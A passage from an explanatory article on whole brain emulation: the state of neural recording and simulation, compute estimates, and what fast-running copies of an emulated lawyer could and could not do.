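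Recording neural activity is further behind. No method can yet capture every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons in the cortex, but less precisely. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of processors, but with simplified neurons. Nobody knows which details a simulation needs, though candidates include the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Benson-Tilsen says thinking needs processes in neurons that take more than a few seconds, and that these are poorly understood.

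Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview cites a prediction market that gave a 48 per cent chance of brain emulation by 2039. Another commenter replies that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because people prefer to bet on questions that settle soon.

A working emulation would have no nerves or muscles to slow it down, and it would not tire unless the model reproduced tiredness. If it ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would read a 10,000-word contract in under three seconds instead of 43 minutes. Its operator could make a hundred copies of a good lawyer. Hinton argues that people can't pool what they learn because their brains are wired differently. That reason would not apply to the copies, which would begin with identical wiring, but nobody knows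 whether averaging the changes each copy undergoes as it learns would work in a brain.

An emulated mind might not run quickly, however. The highest estimate Sotala collected is that running a mind takes 10^25 operations a second. If that estimate is right, a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need nearly four months to produce one second of thought.

Emulation would leave much of the interface constraint in place. An emulated lawyer couldn't absorb a file the way a program does unless engineers knew how to write its contents into her memory, the same obstacle that blocks uploading through an implant. She would read a contract page by page through simulated eyes, and she would still have to turn her intentions into commands. At a thousand times normal speed, though, both would take very little time by the clock.

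None of this would help the lawyer who agreed to the scan, because mapping destroys the brain and so has to wait until she is dead. Her former colleagues would then compete with a copy of her that could work around the clock, as well as with the AI systems they already compete with.
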